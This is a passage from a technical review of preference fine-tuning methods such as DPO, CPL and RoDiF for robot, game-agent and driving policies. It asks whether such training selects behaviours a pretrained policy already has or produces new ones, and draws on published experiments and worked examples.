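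These results depend on the order of the two policies in the KL penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also considers the opposite order, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The optimum then divides each reference probability by a constant minus the reward, instead of multiplying it by an exponential. This penalty has no term for behaviours that the reference policy never shows, so it does not prevent them. For example, if the reference policy always does one thing, and a behaviour it never shows has a reward $4\beta$ higher, the optimal probability of the new behaviour is zero under the usual penalty and 75% under the reversed one.

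### From the optimum to direct preference optimisation

The formula for $\pi^*$ is hard to use directly, because computing $Z$ means adding up over every possible behaviour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid this by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(b) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \beta \log Z$$

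The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Since $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both behaviours, it cancels. The probability that a person prefers $b_w$ to $b_l$ then depends only on the two policies. Replacing the unknown optimum with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(b_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(b_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b_l)}\right)\right]$$

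Here $\text{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, $b_w$ is the preferred behaviour, and $b_l$ is the rejected one. Training raises the probability of $b_w$ relative to $b_l$, with more weight on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so every pair has the same weight.

DPO and the two-stage method with a reward model therefore have the same optimum. Rafailov and colleagues describe the goal as selection. In their example, a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes but write code like the best examples in its training data, even if those examples are rare.

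The standard procedure samples both behaviours in each pair from the reference policy. When the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference on the preferred replies. DPO then reweights a reference that has learned replies the original model may not have produced. A robot developer who did the same with trajectories from another robot would have to measure novelty against the policy as it was before this extra training.

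### Trajectories and environment dynamics

A robot's behaviour is a trajectory $\tau$, and its probability depends on the environment as well as the policy:

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation and $a_t$ the action. The last factor is the environment's dynamics, such as how likely the knife is to slip during a given movement. Both policies act in the same world, so the starting state and the dynamics cancel when one divides their probabilities for the same trajectory:

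$$\log \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(\tau)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid o_t)}$$

Developers therefore don't need a model of the physics to compute the term that DPO uses. A trajectory's probability also stays at zero if the reference policy gives zero probability to any action in it.

The optimum itself carries over exactly only when the dynamics are deterministic. If the knife sometimes slips by chance, tilting the distribution over whole trajectories would make slips less frequent even for the same movement, which no policy can arrange. The tilt then has to apply to the actions. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, a method for fine-tuning diffusion policies, use this form of the optimum:

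$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{Z(o)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(o, a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Q(o, a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ after observation $o$. Each action's probability now changes according to where the action leads, and an action at zero still stays at zero.

The KL cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs at each step, averaged over what the fine-tuned policy observes. If a task has 20 successive choices and the right option starts at 20% each time, raising it to 95% at every step costs a total of about 27 nats. Each change is modest, yet the reference policy would make all 20 choices correctly in only about one rollout in $10^{14}$. The fine-tuned policy is still a reweighting of the reference policy, although in practice nobody would have seen the reference policy produce such a trajectory.

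### Diffusion policies

DPO needs the probability of an action under both the policy being trained and the reference policy. A transformer that predicts action buckets gives this probability directly. A diffusion policy can reach the same action through many sequences of denoising steps, so the action's probability is a sum over all of them, which has no closed form.

One solution replaces the log-probability with a lower bound based on the denoising loss. Developers add noise to the preferred action and compare how accurately the fine-tuned network and the reference network predict that noise. If the fine-tuned network has the smaller error, they treat the action as more probable under that network than under the reference. They do the same for the rejected action and put the difference between the two comparisons into the DPO loss. Vatsa and colleagues cite FKPD, a 2024 method by Shan and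 colleagues, as an example and object that the approximation introduces bias. The difference between two lower bounds need not be close to the difference between the true log-probabilities.

Vatsa and colleagues instead treat each denoising step as a decision. Write $a^K$ for the starting noise and $a^0$ for the finished action. Each step draws the next, less noisy version from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose centre the network determines, so its probability density is easy to calculate. The log-ratio for one action is then a sum over the steps:

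$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{p_\theta(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, o)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, o)}$$

This avoids the bound, but the policy must add some randomness at every step. A flow policy that only follows its learned velocity adds none after the starting noise, so it has no such step-by-step probabilities. The tilt also applies to the whole denoising sequence, not just to the finished action at its end. Because a Gaussian density is never exactly zero, the exclusion of zero-probability behaviours applies to policies with Gaussian steps only if a very small density counts as zero.

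People usually label whole trajectories rather than single actions, so Vatsa and colleagues assume that each step of a preferred trajectory is probably better than the corresponding step of the rejected one, and sum the losses over all steps. For the knife robot, this would credit the reach towards the knife as well as the turn of the wrist that decided the label, even if the reach was the same in both rollouts. In addition, the normaliser $Z(o)$ cancels only when both actions follow the same observation, which is rarely true once two trajectories have separated. The trajectory loss therefore approximates the one they derive for single actions.

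### Contrastive preference learning

Contrastive preference learning (CPL), the regret-based method of Hejna and colleagues, has no reference policy in its basic loss. With a positive constant $\alpha$, and leaving out the discount on later steps, the loss for a preferred segment $\sigma^+$ and a rejected segment $\sigma^-$ is

$$L_{\text{CPL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\sum_{\sigma^+} \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-} \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\right)\right]$$

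DPO scores a behaviour by how much its probability has changed since pretraining, while CPL scores it by the probability itself. Suppose people judge laying the knife on the table to be as good as offering the handle, so each wins half the comparisons, but the pretrained reference policy offers the handle 600 times as often as it lays the knife down. DPO's optimum keeps that ratio because it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded behaviours by the same factor, whereas CPL's optimum makes both equally common.

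The reweighting formula therefore does not apply to CPL, whose optimum does not depend on the reference policy. Pretraining still affects the result through the initial weights and through any extra term that developers add to keep the policy near its data. If CPL preserves a pretrained policy's modes in practice, the cause must be the training process or the data.

### Conditions for the result

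The derivation compares all possible distributions over behaviours, but a network can represent only some of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested bigram policies, which choose each symbol based only on the previous one, starting from eight random base models. KL-penalised training brought the share of valid outputs close to 1 but removed nearly all variety. The trained policies were far from the target distribution, even though other bigram policies were much closer to it.

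The reference policy must also stay fixed. If developers make the fine-tuned policy the new reference after each round, the reweighting factors multiply, so two rounds at $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/2$. A mode that starts at 1% probability with a reward advantage of $4\beta$ would reach 36% after the first round and about 97% after the second. A mode that starts at zero probability would stay at zero after any number of rounds, provided each round reached its exact optimum.

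The comparisons must also cover every behaviour whose reward matters. Pairs sampled from the reference policy seldom include its rare behaviours, so a reward model has to extrapolate their rewards. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* states a strict version of this condition, called global coverage, which requires that no policy give any response more than $C$ times its reference probability. The knife robot's reference policy lays the knife on the table 0.1% of the time, so a policy that always does this requires a $C$ of at least 1,000. A policy that ever uses the sheath violates the condition for any $C$, because the reference policy never uses it. A weaker version applies only to policies within a set KL distance of the reference.

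The labels also affect the final policy. If reviewers always mark handle-first as better, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward gap is infinite. The DPO loss then keeps falling as the blade-first probability approaches zero, for any $\beta$, so in practice the final policy depends on when training stops.

The theorem describes the ideal solution, which gradient descent on a finite set of pairs may not find. The formula adjusts each behaviour separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so a step that favours one behaviour can also change others that appear in no pair. Lambert notes that the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected behaviours, and that the probability of the preferred one can fall during training. If handle-first fell from 60% to 30% and blade-first from 39.9% to 2%, the loss would improve while 68% of the probability went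 to behaviours that nobody had compared. The KL bound also applies only to the ideal optimum. Yamamoto and Kawahara note that a policy can go past it with too much training, and they attribute to this a drop in accuracy late in their own runs.

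## Experiments in which preference training selected an existing behaviour

The reweighting formula describes an ideal optimum, so only experiments can show what preference training does in practice. To show that preference training selected an existing behaviour, researchers must count how often the reference policy produced that behaviour before that training. Some have done this, while others assumed the behaviour was there or supplied it through new demonstrations.

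### The jump pads in *Bleeding Edge*

The clearest case is the game agent that Jelley and colleagues trained on human play. Players in *Bleeding Edge* start at one of four nearby spawn points on a small island and run to one of three jump pads, which throw them onto different parts of the main island. A good run takes about ten seconds. Random exploration never reached a pad, while the base agent reached one in 56% of runs. Jelley and colleagues wanted the agent to always go to the same pad.

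Jelley and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning on 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, all with the same character. The agent then reached a pad in 89% of runs and used the three pads more evenly than before. An identical network trained only on the 300 runs failed about twice as often and spread its runs less widely across the pads. Some behaviour from the original training also survived. When the fine-tuned agent missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it sometimes turned round and came back, although none of the 300 runs showed this. Agents without the earlier training kept running into the wall. Jelley and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

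They next recorded 2,400 runs of the fine-tuned agent, using 1,000 to train reward models and the rest to test them. A program ranked runs to the preferred pad first, runs to another pad second and failed runs last, with quicker runs ahead of slower ones in each group. The reward model that used features from the agent's own transformer passed 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons. Reward models that used random projections of the images did worse at every number of comparisons, so the agent's features already held information that helped tell good runs from bad ones.

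In the last stage, the agent was trained by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores for 9,600 episodes, about a day of game time. When the target was the left pad, the agent learned to reach it consistently, even with a reward model trained on only 100 comparisons. This supports the prediction that few comparisons suffice, although the agent still needed thousands of episodes to learn from them.

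### Why the right pad was harder

With the right pad as the target, the same procedure stalled at a success rate of about 40%. The two tasks look equally difficult, so Jelley and colleagues examined where the fine-tuned agent's successful runs started. Runs to the left pad started fairly evenly from all four spawn points, but only 1% of the runs that reached the right pad started from the spawn points on the right.

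Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen what the agent actually does. The reference policy reached the right pad often overall, but almost never from the right-hand spawns, which made up half of the starting points. If the right pad accounted for about 30% of all runs, as an even split would imply, the agent reached it in only about 0.6% of runs from those spawns. At that rate, about 30 of the 4,800 online episodes that began there would have shown the wanted behaviour. An agent that always succeeded from the left-hand spawns and never from the right-hand ones would score 50%, so a result near 40% suggests that the agent learned little beyond the left-hand half of the task.

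To fix this, Jelley and colleagues used the reward model to score the recorded training runs, then trained the agent to imitate the top 20% before the online stage. They call this step preference fine-tuning, using the term more narrowly than usual. The agent then learned to reach the right pad in nearly every run within the same number of online episodes. The step also sped up learning for the left pad.

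The repair probably involved more than choosing among the runs available at each starting point. If the top 20% came from all 1,000 training runs, the agent imitated 200 runs, and given the 1% share, only about two of them would have begun at the right-hand spawns. The agent must then have applied much of what it learned from the left-hand spawns to the right-hand ones, which is possible because the same weights choose its actions everywhere.

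In another comparison, Jelley and colleagues applied the online stage directly to the base agent, without the 300 selected runs. The base agent reached the pads less often but by more varied routes. It learned to reach the left and right pads more evenly, but more slowly and with a lower final success rate. Supervised fine-tuning had made the agent more reliable but some routes rarer, so a behaviour that looks nearly absent just before preference training may have been more common earlier.

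One limit of the study is that its preferences came from a program rather than from people. Another is that a reward model can learn the wrong preference even from correct labels. For the right pad, the accuracy of the reward models with random features fell to about 20% as the number of comparisons grew. Jelley and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to favour short runs from the bottom-left spawn point, where 84% of the successful right-pad runs began.

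The experiment also limited how far the agent could change, because Jelley and colleagues updated only the small network that turns the transformer's features into actions in the last two stages. This is probably why they found a KL penalty unnecessary. The agent could combine its existing features in new ways but could not learn new ones. Any success would count as superficial by a standard like that of Chen, Perin and colleagues, who looked at changes to a language model's output layer. The experiment shows that selection was enough for this task, but it gave the agent little opportunity to do anything else.

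### Robot modes counted before and after training

Vatsa and colleagues also measured the preferred behaviour before preference training, in five manipulation tasks from the D3IL benchmark. The pretrained diffusion policies could do each task in more than one way. The researchers chose one way per task as preferred and paired every preferred trajectory with every rejected one, so 20 of each gave 400 pairs. They then trained with their method, RoDiF, on correct labels and on sets with some labels reversed.

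| Task | Preferred mode | Share before | Share after, correct labels | Share after, 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | pass on the left | 20% | 88% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | red block to red target | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | red, then blue | 23% | 38% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | push from the inside | 82% | 90% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | red, blue, green | 26% | 52% | 41% |

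In four of the tasks, the preferred mode was in the minority before training but still appeared in about a fifth or more of the rollouts. Reweighting alone could therefore have produced all five increases. In the obstacle task, the success rate after training was also 88%, which suggests that every successful rollout now passed on the left. 100 rollouts are too few to tell whether the right-hand route was gone or only rare.

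The size of the changes is harder to reconcile with the formula. Training multiplied the odds of the preferred mode by about 29 in the obstacle task and 9 in the pushing task, but only by about 3 for stacking and 2 for sorting. Vatsa and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for the first two tasks and 0.005 for the other three. A smaller $\beta$ should allow larger changes, yet stacking and sorting changed less. The tasks and learning rates also differed, and the stacking figures come from only 20 rollouts per evaluation. Even so, the sorting and stacking policies probably stopped well short of their optimum.

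RoDiF differs from ordinary DPO mainly in how it treats wrong labels. Each label can be thought of as ruling out every policy that ranks the pair the other way, so a single wrong label rules out the policy the person wants. RoDiF lets the policy rank pairs differently from a set share of the labels. With correct labels, the two methods performed about equally well, but DPO deteriorated faster as errors increased. In the pushing task, the policy switched to the other mode once more than half of the labels were wrong. In one test on the same task, ten preferred and ten rejected trajectories were enough to raise the chosen mode to 76%.

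Vatsa and colleagues varied $\beta$ in the obstacle task with 20% of the labels reversed. With $\beta = 1$, the policy stayed in its pretrained mode. With very small values, its movements became less smooth and it hit obstacles. A value of 0.1 worked best. They also tried SimPO, a preference method whose loss contains no reference policy. Even with correct labels, SimPO reduced the success rate from 78% to 43%. With 20% of the labels reversed, it reduced the rate to 10%. RoDiF's success rates in the same two conditions were 88% and 86%.

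### A route that the pretrained policy may never have taken

In *FDPP*, by Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), it is less clear that the preferred behaviour existed before fine-tuning. They trained a reward model on human labels and used it to fine-tune diffusion policies by reinforcement learning. In Push-T, a block-pushing task, the preference was for the tip of the robot's arm to avoid an area at the bottom right of the workspace. In a block-stacking task, one preference was for a smaller horizontal distance between the two blocks and another was for a smaller angle between them. For each reward model, an annotator labelled 1,024 pairs of single moments rather than whole rollouts.

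For Push-T, the reported figure rose from 0% before fine-tuning to 100% after it. This makes sense only as the share of rollouts that stayed out of the forbidden area. On that reading, none of the pretrained policy's measured rollouts avoided the area. The text instead describes the figure as the share that entered, which would mean that training caused what it was meant to prevent. The average rollout grew from 58 to 120 steps and the success rate fell from 98% to 90%, as expected if the robot had to take a longer route.

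The route around the area may still have been a rare mode of the pretrained policy. Zhang and colleagues' Push-T policies took their less favoured direction so rarely that a few dozen rollouts could easily miss it, and Chen and colleagues do not say how many rollouts they measured.

The annotator compared single positions, which didn't require anyone to have seen the route. From these comparisons, the reward model could learn that positions outside the area were better, even if every rollout entered the area at some point. Reinforcement learning could then combine familiar positions into a new route, in which case the parts of the behaviour would have existed beforehand but the whole might not have.

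In the stacking task, the average final distance between the blocks fell from 3.9 to 0.9 centimetres under the first preference, and the average final angle fell from 33 to 21 degrees under the second. The success rate rose from 88% to 92% and 96% respectively, because a well-centred or well-aligned block is also stable. Without the full spread of distances, we can't tell whether the pretrained policy already placed some blocks within a centimetre of each other, and so whether training favoured its best placements or produced better ones.

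Chen and colleagues also studied the KL penalty, which they applied to the sum of the divergences at each denoising step. This sum is never smaller than the divergence between the final actions. In Push-T, a heavy penalty left the policy almost unchanged, while a light one let it follow the reward model more closely but sharply lowered the success rate. The reward concerned only the forbidden area and not pushing the block into place, so only the penalty kept the original task in the objective. In the stacking task, changing the penalty had a less regular effect.

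### A preferred behaviour taken from new demonstrations

In some preference experiments, people supply the preferred behaviour, so success does not show that the policy already had it. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, had two real robot arms fold trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. They defined three folding styles for each garment. When the first style was the target, they trained the reference policy on 100 demonstrations of the third, then supplied 60 demonstrations of the first as preferred and 60 of the second as rejected. They rotated the roles so that each style was the target once.

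The reference policy therefore learned from a different style, and Moletta and colleagues do not report whether it ever produced the target style unprompted. All the styles may share some movements, but the full sequence probably came from the 60 new demonstrations. As with preferred replies from another writer, the new information is in the preferred trajectories, not the labels.

As a baseline, they trained a diffusion policy by imitation on the same 60 preferred demonstrations. Each policy made ten attempts at each of the nine combinations of garment and style, earning points for every correct pick and place up to a total of 1. Besides DPO, they tested three methods that use the rejected demonstrations differently. Relative preference optimisation (RPO) compares each preferred example with all the rejected ones in a batch and gives more weight to those that look similar to it. Kahneman-Tversky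 optimisation (KTO) labels individual examples good or bad without pairing them. The new method, RKO, adds RPO's similarity weights to KTO.

| Method | Average score over nine tasks | Tasks in which it beat imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.56 | – |
| DPO | 0.55 | 5 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.61 | 7 of 9 |
| KTO | 0.66 | 8 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.69 | 9 of 9 |

Only RKO outperformed imitation in every task, and DPO did no better than imitation on average, although Moletta and colleagues conclude that preference methods consistently outperform imitation. Scores varied widely between attempts, with standard deviations often between 0.2 and 0.4. In a statistical test that counted scores of at least 0.75 as successes, the researchers estimated an 87% probability that RKO was better than imitation for trousers and a 70% probability for sleeves. With only 20 preferred demonstrations of one trouser-folding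 style, RKO did worst of all the methods.

These results suggest that examples of what to avoid can make new demonstrations more useful. They are weak evidence for selection, because the experiment did not require the reference policy to have already learned the preferred style.

### Driving and traffic models

Researchers in automated driving often present preference training as choosing among behaviours a model can already produce. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), the key question in many situations is which of several feasible trajectories is more appropriate. For instance, a car behind a cyclist may be able either to wait or to overtake safely.

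Some methods take the preferred trajectory from the model's own outputs, which guarantees that the model can produce it. In the iterative form of DPO that *DriveDPO* (2025) describes, the policy generates several candidate trajectories and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example. *Direct Preference Optimization-Enhanced Multi-Guided Diffusion Model for Traffic Scenario Generation* (2025) also takes both examples from its own model. The preferred trajectory may still be rare, since the best of 50 candidates may be of a kind that the policy produces only once in 50 attempts.

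*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies preferences to how a planner chooses among trajectories. The planner proposes several trajectories and scores each one, and training aims to make the scores match actual driving quality. Training evaluates each candidate separately rather than in pairs, so trajectories that would not have entered any pair still contribute. Better scores can improve the car's driving even if the planner proposes the same trajectories.

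*VL-DPO* (2026) partially tests how much such selection achieves. It uses a vision-language model to compare driving trajectories, with up to 11 comparisons per scene. DPO on these comparisons alone raised a pretrained motion model's score on a measure based on human preferences to 7.44. Combining DPO with imitation of the trajectory that people rated highest raised the score to 8.16, higher than either method alone.

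*Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) derives its preferences from the pretraining demonstrations, with no new human labels. In simulations of more than 100 road users, training on these preferences made the movements of a one-million-parameter model more realistic, and comparable to those of much larger models trained by imitation. The preferences added no information from outside the demonstrations, so the improvement most likely came from making better use of behaviour already in them.

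Work on personal driving styles rests on a stronger assumption. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the demonstrations as a mixture of styles,

$$P_{\text{data}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P_i(x)$$

where $x$ is a trajectory, $P_i$ is the distribution of trajectories in style $i$, and $w_i$ is that style's share of the data. They argue that a model trained on the mixture mostly produces the common styles and seldom shows the best behaviour unless one draws a very large number of samples. On this account, an assertive driver's way of overtaking is already in the data, and fine-tuning only needs to make it more likely. But a style's presence in the demonstrations does not ensure that the trained planner can produce it, as the Push-T policies that lost one of two equally common directions show.

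*Drive As You Like* (2025) also starts from a single planner trained by imitation, but gives each driving strategy its own output head, initialised from the same pretrained model. A language model interprets the passenger's request and chooses the strategy. The paper warns that preference training can damage a planner's general ability, and it has the planner learn that ability separately from styles.

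Li and colleagues instead fine-tune the planner on a separate set of human trajectories in the desired style. For each scene, the planner generates $K$ trajectories, and each earns a reward $r_k$ that is higher the closer it lies to the human one. The update then depends on how each trajectory compares with the rest of its group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_K)}$$

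Training makes trajectories with a positive $A_k$ more likely and those with a negative $A_k$ less likely. An additional imitation loss, computed on samples from the original planner, helps preserve its general driving ability. Each update resembles selection because it favours the best of the planner's own samples. Over many updates, however, the planner could move to a style that none of its original samples showed, because trajectories vary continuously and some sample is nearly always slightly closer to the human trajectory than the others.

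## The case that fine-tuning produces new behaviour

There are two main reasons to think that fine-tuning can do more than select. First, preference losses don't constrain behaviours outside the compared pairs, so training can move probability to behaviours that no reviewer saw. Second, a policy that keeps acting and learning from the results can move, over successive updates, to behaviour that its pretrained version never showed. The evidence for the second comes from reinforcement learning with rewards, so it applies to preference fine-tuning only where a reward model fitted to preferences supplies those rewards.

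### Likelihood displacement

Lambert notes that the DPO loss can improve while the preferred behaviour becomes less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and measure it by the average log-probability of the preferred responses.

An example with three actions shows how this can happen. A transformer turns its input into a vector $h$ and gives each action $z$ a score $w_z \cdot h$, where $w_z$ is a vector belonging to that action. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If the action vectors stay fixed, training on "handle-first is better than blade-first" moves $h$ in the direction $w_{\text{handle}} - w_{\text{blade}}$. The score of every action, including those in no pair, therefore changes in proportion to

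$$w_z \cdot (w_{\text{handle}} - w_{\text{blade}})$$

Suppose the vectors are $(2, 0)$ for handle-first, $(2, -1)$ for blade-first and $(0, 3)$ for laying the knife on the table. The two handovers have similar vectors because both reach towards the person. Their difference is $(0, 1)$. Moving $h$ a distance $s$ in that direction leaves the handle-first score unchanged, lowers the blade-first score by $s$ and raises the table score by $3s$. Starting from the reference policy in the first section, the probabilities become:

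| Distance moved, $s$ | Handle-first | Blade-first | Lays the knife on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 78.2% | 19.1% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 5.1% | 38.2% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 0.2% | 92.9% |

The loss falls at every step, because handle-first goes from 1.5 times to about 30 times as likely as blade-first. Training would have looked successful if it had stopped at $s = 1$, but by the last row the robot nearly always lays the knife on the table.

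Razin and colleagues observed such shifts in language models. Each of their prompts contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After brief supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt at a time. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the gain went to harmless variants such as "yes". Earlier researchers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity or to interference between many examples, but neither explains why it appears with one prompt and one-token answers.

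The effect also appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs that the model represents in similar ways. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the preferred and rejected responses, their similarity score is

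$$H^+ \cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the fall in refusals more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss. Robot pairs may be especially prone to displacement because two rollouts from the same policy often share most of their movements, but these tests covered only language models.

None of this refutes the strict claim about support, because displacement moves probability among behaviours that already had some. The table handover had a probability of 0.1% before fine-tuning, and every language model could already write "Yes". But displacement does undermine the idea that the preferences determine which behaviour is selected, since fine-tuning in the example raised the probability of a behaviour that no reviewer had compared with any other.

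### Keeping a diffusion policy near its data

A robot with continuous actions has many more places for lost probability to go, and most of them are useless movements. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, designed a method to prevent this. It is FKPD, the method whose approximation of action probabilities Vatsa and colleagues criticised. FKPD first trains a diffusion policy on all the recorded data, and then adds preference training with a penalty on $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the opposite order from the usual one. Up to a constant, and with the recorded data $D$ standing in for the reference policy, the objective is

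$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{sigmoid}\big(\rho \log \pi(\sigma^+) - \rho \log \pi(\sigma^-)\big)\right] - \mu\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \in D}[\log \pi(\sigma)]$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the preferences and $\mu$ the strength of the penalty. The second term is ordinary imitation, so the policy keeps practising the recorded behaviour while it learns the preferences. In practice, denoising errors take the place of the log-probabilities.

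This is consistent with the theory because DPO never computes the usual penalty during training. An exact penalty in the usual order excludes behaviours outside the reference policy's support, while the opposite order permits them. In DPO's loss, the reference policy contributes only a fixed number for each pair, which shifts the gap that the loss aims for, so the denoising errors on both members of a pair can grow together. The imitation term counteracts this growth directly. Because probabilities must add up to one, keeping probability on recorded actions leaves less for other actions.

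Shan and colleagues first compared the two penalties on a toy problem, where a diffusion model generated points from several clusters and the reward increased towards one corner. With the usual penalty, many of the new points lay outside every cluster, though their rewards were fairly high. With the opposite order, most points stayed within the clusters. They then used three simulated arm tasks and three simulated walking robots, with a program supplying the preferences. The table gives the change in success rate, or in total reward for the walking robots, relative to the score before preference training:

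| Task | FKPD | Usual KL order | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Opening a drawer | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Pressing a button | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Walker | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| Half-cheetah | +15% | −45% | −101% |

In the drawer and walker tasks, the policy trained without a penalty learned to rank the pairs correctly, but its denoising errors rose sharply on both preferred and rejected segments. The errors also rose noticeably under the usual penalty, while FKPD kept them under control.

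Preference training on recorded data can thus move a policy far from the behaviour it learned. But most of these departures failed, which fits the selection view. The method that kept the policy close to its data did best in five of the six tasks, and Shan and colleagues describe its second stage as a search within the distribution learned in the first. The comparison does not show whether feedback could have made a departure useful, because the policy never tried its new actions during training and so could not learn from the results.

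### Rewards moved away from the demonstrations

Reinforcement learning provides that feedback. In the experiments that follow, the rewards came from the task itself, with no preference comparisons.

Longhini and colleagues tested how far such training can move a diffusion policy from its demonstrations. In their simple navigation task, an agent starts at the centre of a plane and moves in small steps to one of four goals. After pretraining the policy on demonstrations that reached all four, they rotated the goals by 22.5 or 45 degrees and rewarded the agent for reaching the new positions. If the goals are evenly spaced, the larger rotation puts each new goal midway between two old ones.

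They compared several ways of fine-tuning. Diffusion policy policy optimisation (DPPO) treats denoising steps as decisions and changes the network's weights. A second version of DPPO used the full denoising process and trained its last ten steps. The residual method freezes the pretrained policy and trains a small network that adds a limited correction to each action. Noise steering also freezes the policy, but trains a second network to choose the starting noise. The table shows how many of the four goals each method reached reliably, meaning with a success rate of at least 80%, averaged over three training runs:

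| Method | Goals rotated by π/8 | Goals rotated by π/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual correction | 4 | 2 |
| DPPO | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| DPPO, last ten steps | 0.33 | 0 |
| Noise steering | 1 | 0.33 |

DPPO followed the reward at both rotations, π/8 and π/4, and reached some goal in every episode, though it stopped reaching about half of the goals. The version that trained the last ten steps succeeded in only 66% and 32% of episodes. Noise steering always succeeded at π/8 but averaged 33% at π/4, where the spread of its results matches one training run succeeding every time and the other two never succeeding.

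The DPPO result is good evidence for new behaviour, because the agent reliably travelled in directions that no demonstration had taken. A defender of the selection view can reply that the agent moves in small, noisy steps, so a path in a new direction may consist entirely of steps that the pretrained policy would sometimes take, even if it would almost never take them in that order. Noise steering partly supports this reply, since it reached rotated goals without changing the policy's weights. At π/4, steering succeeded in one of three runs, which suggests that the frozen policy could reach at least one of the new goals and that the other two runs may have failed to find the right noise. But DPPO succeeded in all three runs at that angle, so changing the weights seems to have become more useful as the goals moved further from the demonstrations.

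### Mode collapse

The same experiments show how much behaviour reinforcement learning can remove. In a task called *Avoid*, a simulated robot arm has to cross a table between obstacles, and there are 24 distinct routes. The pretrained policy succeeded in 94% of its rollouts and could follow 20 of the routes reliably. Fine-tuning raised the success rate to between 98% and 100% but left few routes:

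| Method | Reliable routes out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20 |
| DPPO | 6.33 |
| Noise steering | 2 |
| Residual correction | 1 |
| DPPO, last ten steps | 1 |

Longhini and colleagues suggest that differences in route length caused this mode collapse. All the routes lead to success, but training favours the shorter ones because it discounts later rewards by 1% per step. A reward that arrives 50 steps later therefore counts for about 40% less. These methods also had no explicit term for preserving the pretrained policy's modes, so even a small advantage could grow over many updates.

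Collapse depended on the task. When the arm had to touch a ball from either side of an obstacle, the success rate rose from 32% to over 90%, and every method kept both approaches. When it had to stand a peg upright by gripping either end, DPPO and the residual method raised the success rate from 14% to nearly 100%, but the arm solved the task reliably from only one end. With noise steering, the arm kept using both ends, but its success rate was lower, at 78%.

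The selection view predicts this kind of narrowing, and the figures from *Avoid* show no sign of a new route. The evidence from the peg task is less clear. A policy that fails 86% of the time must become more precise to succeed almost every time, and counting routes does not show whether its better attempts were already that precise.

To reduce collapse, Longhini and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which mode the policy was following and added a reward for keeping the modes distinguishable. With this reward, the methods kept between 7.33 and 10 routes in *Avoid*, at most half of the original 20. In the navigation task, residual correction with the extra reward reached all four goals even after the π/4 rotation. A policy can therefore adapt to a new reward without losing its variety, at least in a simple setting.

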